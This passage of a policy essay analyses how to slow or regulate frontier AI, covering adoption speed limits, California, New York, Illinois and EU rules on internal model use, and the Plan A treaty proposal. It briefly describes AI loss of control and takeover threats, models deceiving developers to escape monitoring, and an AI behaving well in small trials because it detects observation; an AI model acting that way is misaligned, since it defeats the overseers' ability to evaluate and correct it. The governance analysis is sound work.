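Bernardi and colleagues offer a useful way to plan how to use the time. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of availability, and divide it into three kinds. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage when it does succeed. For an attack on a power grid, avoidance could mean agreements to prosecute hackers across borders, defence could mean AI that detects intruders, and remedy could mean spare equipment and plans for rapid repair. If each cut the remaining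 expected harm by 30%, together they would cut the total by about two thirds.

Societies rarely get such protection just by waiting. Bernardi and colleagues cite British pedestrians, who became safer partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, as well as their own caution. Some of the best preparations don't require AI. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment and building vaccine factories that can expand quickly, though she stresses that she is not a biosecurity expert. She is also pessimistic about what would happen if several new threats arrived within a few years, and does not offer buffers as an answer to AI takeover.

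### Learning from gradual use

The Comet was the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people. Engineers put a Comet's body in a water tank, repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure, and found that the metal cracked after far fewer flights than its designers had expected. Manufacturers built later jets differently. Because airlines had bought only a few Comets, engineers found the flaw before most passengers had flown in a jet, but they found it only because people were already flying in Comets.

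*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models this problem mathematically. People learn about a technology by using more of it, which is risky, and by letting time pass, which delays its benefits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of being harmful. At full use, it produces 1 unit of benefit a year if safe and 15 units of harm a year if harmful. Once people have adopted it, they can't reduce their use.

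| What society does | Expected value in year 1 | Expected value in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts fully at once | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Adopts at a tenth of full scale, learns the truth, then expands if safe | −0.06 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Waits, and time alone reveals the truth | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Waits, and time alone reveals nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is best if researchers can find the problem without anyone using the technology. If the problem shows up only in use, a small trial is much better than either no use or widespread use.

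In the full model, a firm chooses the technology's scale in each period and can never reduce it. Society gains from a larger scale if the technology is good and loses if it is bad. The firm gives more weight to the gains relative to the harm than society does, and it may know more than the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an "adaptive speed limit", which forbids the firm to expand the technology faster than the regulator would, given what the regulator knows so far.

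The limit works because a firm that chooses to stay below it probably has worrying information. The firm cares less about the harm than society does, so anything that makes it hesitate should worry society too. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if there are finitely many possible scales, this is the only policy that has that guarantee and that the regulator would not later have reason to replace.

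Slow adoption acts like a speed limit, but it depends on prices, habits and paperwork, so it doesn't reliably tighten after bad news or loosen after good news. The model also uses one scale for both development and deployment. That simplifies the mathematics but obscures the case that matters most for threats inside a laboratory, where a company makes its AI far more capable while outside use hardly changes. The regulator's guarantee also depends on accurate information. If an AI behaves well in small trials because it can tell that people are watching, the regulator could raise the limit too soon.

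Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because people learned a lot from continued scaling and it caused no significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. That incident was small enough to support their case for learning by doing, but outsiders could learn from it only after companies disclosed it.

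Small public failures are easier to learn from. California's regulators restricted Waymo after its cars made errors on a freeway. They could not have done so if Waymo had tested only in simulation. When people rarely use new capabilities, as with ChatGPT's reasoning models before GPT-5, voters and officials may be judging AI by versions that are years out of date. The gap between what companies have and what everyone else understands then grows, even without secrecy. But some lessons soon become outdated, because a company may replace a model before anyone has finished studying its failures.

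### Three meanings of "slowing down"

Slower capability means companies take longer to build more powerful models. Slower release means they keep a new model from outsiders for longer. Slower uptake means people can use a model but don't, or don't trust it with much. Treating the three as one is confusing because they affect different threats.

| Threat | Slower capability | Slower release | Slower uptake |
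|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control inside a company | Delays it | No direct delay, and could keep it hidden | Delays it only by reducing money or useful feedback |
| Takeover using powers people have handed to AI | Delays it | Delays it | Delays it |
| Coup by a few people with exclusive access | Delays it | Could make it easier | Delays it if it relies on automated armed forces |
| Biological or cyber attack | Delays it | Delays it until attackers get a similar model | Little delay, and defenders may be less prepared |
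| Nuclear false alarm | Little delay if existing AI is enough | Little delay if the military has private access | Delays it if nuclear commands are the ones holding back |
| Gradual disempowerment | Delays it if existing AI can't replace most workers | Delays it | Delays it |

Slowing capability progress has the broadest effect, but its value also depends on how people use the extra time. Gan separates the risk of having a model in the world, which builds up every month, from the risk of moving to a more capable one, which depends on the size of the step. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so the monthly risk has longer to build up and the total risk can increase unless something else changes.

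As an invented example, suppose that operating AI adds 0.01 a month to the cumulative hazard and that reaching some level of capability adds 0.3 in total. A cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). Reaching that level in 18 months gives H = 0.48 and a 38% chance of catastrophe. Taking 36 months with no safety research gives H = 0.66 and a 48% chance. If safety research halved both hazards throughout the 36 months, the chance would fall to 28%. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces either hazard.

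Slowing AI capabilities might also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, acknowledge that safety researchers may need more capable models, both to study and to help with the work. They still oppose a race, partly because it leaves less time for careful deployment and for society to adapt. Their case seems strongest for preparations that don't depend on the newest models, such as replacing a hospital's old computers or building a vaccine factory.

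Slower release and slower uptake are riskier when capability keeps advancing. Companies could have systems that few outsiders have tested, while defenders are still preparing for older ones. If a leak or a commercial race then made those systems available all at once, people could adopt them much faster than they adopted earlier models, with few smaller failures beforehand as warning.

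## Which rules apply at each level of adoption?

Some threats need no customers, so a law that applies only once a product is sold comes too late to prevent them. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that also cover what a company does with its own unreleased models, and the European Union's AI Act may do so in some cases. Most of these laws require companies to assess and report risks but let them decide whether to go ahead.

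### Weights and internal use

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the country. The governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the duty to publish a transparency report begins only at release.

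Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also have duties that begin before a model is released. They must publish a plan that explains how they protect unreleased weights from theft, how they review risks before using a model extensively internally, and how they would handle a model that gets around oversight. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

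The law sets no security standard for weights and no level of risk at which internal use has to stop. A model could go from first internal use to release in the three months between summaries, as Claude Mythos Preview might have done in about six weeks. The maximum penalty is $1 million, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and made the internal assessments confidential.

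The revenue threshold makes the law depend partly on adoption. Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing until it has built a superintelligence, could stay below $500 million in revenue as long as investors funded it. It would still have to report serious incidents if its models were large enough, but it would not have to publish a plan or tell the state about internal risks.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a company would not have to report that a foreign spy agency had copied its best model if nobody was hurt. A loss of control also has to injure someone to count. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but not if it does so in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have been reportable.

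New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. Under the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amended the act, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state. The statement lists little more than the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so the requirement is closer to registration than to a research licence.

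Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, audits start in 2028. Auditors can see unredacted documents and must not have a financial interest in the company. They check whether the company has followed the law and its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could still pass.

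### When does the EU's law begin?

The EU's rules for general-purpose models start to apply when a company first makes a model available on the European market. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), building a model into a system that the company puts into service can also trigger them. The exemption for purely internal uses does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which include the most capable ones.

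That seems to bring internal use within the law, but Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, describes the question as open. The act defines "putting into service" to cover a developer's own use in the Union, which supports including internal use. But it also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a system goes on sale or into service. A company that used its model only for AI research would presumably try to claim the first exemption. A model used only by staff in California would be even harder to cover, because the definition refers to use in the Union.

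The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act, applies earlier in a model's life. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks during development, including a model's ability to automate AI research, and to proceed only if they find those risks acceptable. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, therefore group the Code with the California and New York laws as requiring plans and reports for internal use. This grouping is convincing for a model that a company intends to sell in Europe, but less clearly right for one it never sells, like the second generation of agents in *AI 2027*.

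| Rule | Before release | At release | After a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published safety plan and regular summaries of internal risks | Transparency report | Report within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | Transparency report | Report within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, but with the plan from 2028, plus a yearly audit | Transparency report | Report within 72 hours |
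| EU AI Act and Code | Risk assessment for models headed for sale, unclear for models never sold | Report to the EU's AI Office before sale | Report within 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| US order of June 2026 | Developers may ask whether a model is covered | Optional government access beforehand | No reporting duty |

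The EU reporting times come from BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

### Government access before release

The American order in the last row is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary arrangement in which a developer gives the government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The arrangement covers models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold in classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. It would not cover a model that was dangerous only because it could help with biological weapons.

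Some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, but the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. Early access could help the government and the operators of essential services fix weaknesses before attackers can sign up to use the model, but it doesn't limit how the developer's own researchers use the model in the meantime.

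Congress could replace the state laws. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 that would set one national standard with independent audits and 24-hour reporting of critical incidents.

### Critical users and wide use

These laws largely leave out the armed forces, although a single command might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The AI Act exempts systems for military, defence and national security purposes, as Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide* notes. The three state laws exclude lawful federal government activity from their definition of catastrophic risk. Military rules therefore have to cover these uses. A 2023 Pentagon directive required senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the Pentagon can change its own directives.

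The state laws also define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This is far below Chin's threshold of several million deaths, so the laws cover many smaller disasters. But gradual disempowerment falls outside the definition because it has no single incident. The definition is also limited to help with weapons of mass destruction, crimes and cyberattacks that an AI commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control, so it might not cover a coup by a chief executive using perfectly obedient AI.

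A few European rules depend on how widely people use a system. The European Commission can consider a model's reach when deciding whether it poses a systemic risk, and the AI Act presumes a high impact on the European market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Financial regulators can designate a technology supplier as critical to banks and oversee it directly. These rules could help with a failure that many firms share, but none limits how many institutions may rely on one model.

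### Pathogens, chemicals and reactors

Other dangerous research faces rules long before there is a product to sell. Stix and colleagues compared AI companies' internal use of their models with work on pathogens, new chemicals, pesticides and experimental reactors, among other things. They found recurring requirements to assess risks, share safety information with selected parties and restrict access.

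In the United States, early rules on the most dangerous pathogens mainly covered laboratories that sent or received them. After the anthrax letters, Congress extended the rules to possession, so a laboratory must now register before it can hold these pathogens, and its staff need security checks before they can handle them. This is like moving from regulating the release of an AI model to regulating possession of its weights. But rules on access are weakest against people who are authorized to have it. If the FBI was right, the anthrax attacker was Bruce Ivins, a trusted specialist at an army laboratory.

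A company that wants to make a new chemical in the United States must notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days beforehand, and the agency must assess the risk before production starts. Small quantities for research are exempt, which makes sense for chemicals because a few grams in a laboratory usually threaten few people. An exemption for AI research is harder to justify, since the model doing the research may be the most capable one in existence.

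Reactors face the strictest rules of the three. In December 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a construction permit for Hermes, a test reactor in Tennessee that is not meant to generate electricity. Its developer needs a separate licence to run it. The AI equivalent would be one permit to train a model and another to use it internally, which none of the AI laws described here requires.

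Regulators know roughly which pathogens and reactors are dangerous before work begins, but they rarely know this about a new AI model. A computing threshold gives them something to measure in advance, though it is crude because better methods let later models reach the same ability with less computing.

### Resilience or restriction?

Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow change in the labour market but not their account of the risks. He worries about cyberattacks, biological weapons and dangerous abilities that surprise even the developers. In a passage Narayanan and Kapoor quote, he says he can understand a plan that "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

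Thompson also takes self-improving AI seriously, citing Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance of it by 2028. Restricting sales might keep a dangerous model from a terrorist, but it would not prevent a company from using that model to build a better one. The remedy Thompson names therefore addresses only some of the threats he uses to justify exceptional measures.

In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They point to the American government's 1990s attempts to restrict encryption software, including a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and the government eventually rolled back the restrictions, and online banking came to depend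 on encryption.

They worry that restrictions on AI would keep growing. If a rule on the leading companies failed because open-weight models soon caught up, the government might restrict those too, and then require licenses for research. They would rather pay people to find security flaws in the software of schools, hospitals and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. These measures work whichever AI model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none.

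Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs competent work by many agencies, and that the US government is not good at this. They don't reject every restriction, and they see voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare.

The essay's argument is strongest when applied to misuse, the threat it addresses, and less persuasive for loss of control inside a laboratory. A company is not directly responsible when a terrorist misuses a model it sold, but it is responsible when it loses control of its own model, so restricting it in that case would not burden an innocent party. Resilience would still help if the model then attacked a hospital, but it would do little to keep the company in control.

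### Plan A

The AI Futures Project has proposed a much larger restriction in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Daniel Kokotajlo explains in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The United States and China would agree to prevent runaway improvement by AI research systems and verify that neither was cheating. Other countries with major AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain would join later. Superintelligence would arrive in 2040 instead of within a few years.

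Under the plan, companies would publish how they train their models and what their research systems are doing, but customers' conversations would stay private. Other companies and countries could then catch up, so that nobody had a monopoly on the strongest AI. Kokotajlo says it would be much better if AI companies automated other jobs first and "saved their own job for last". If the deal collapsed, the parties would destroy the data centres built since it began, because otherwise a renewed race would start with far more computing power than before.

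Plan A mainly targets loss of control and concentration of power. It would slow the research that could lead to either while encouraging everyone else to adopt AI. The plan could make other threats worse. Publishing training methods would help would-be attackers as well as safety researchers, although the limit on capability would restrict what attackers could build. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037, and people live partly on a citizens' dividend. Kulveit and colleagues' objection to such payments would apply here, because people would depend on the state after losing the leverage that work gave them.

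Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare and inspect, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up. Both claims could be right, because an attacker may need only a few chips to run an existing model, whereas automating frontier research takes an enormous number. Inspecting data centres therefore looks more promising for preventing a runaway research programme than for keeping existing AI capabilities from terrorists.

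The plan still needs two rivals to cooperate closely for more than a decade. Its authors estimate a 5 to 20% chance that it or something similar will happen, and Kokotajlo thinks that even if it does, there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

He also supports smaller steps that a single country could take first, such as requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and at most 20% for research. At Anthropic, where the split was roughly the reverse in the first half of 2026, this would cut research computing by about three quarters if the total stayed the same. In Gan's model, research would then go half as fast. The company could regain some of that speed by finding more customers and buying more chips to serve them, so under this rule faster adoption would let the company do more research.
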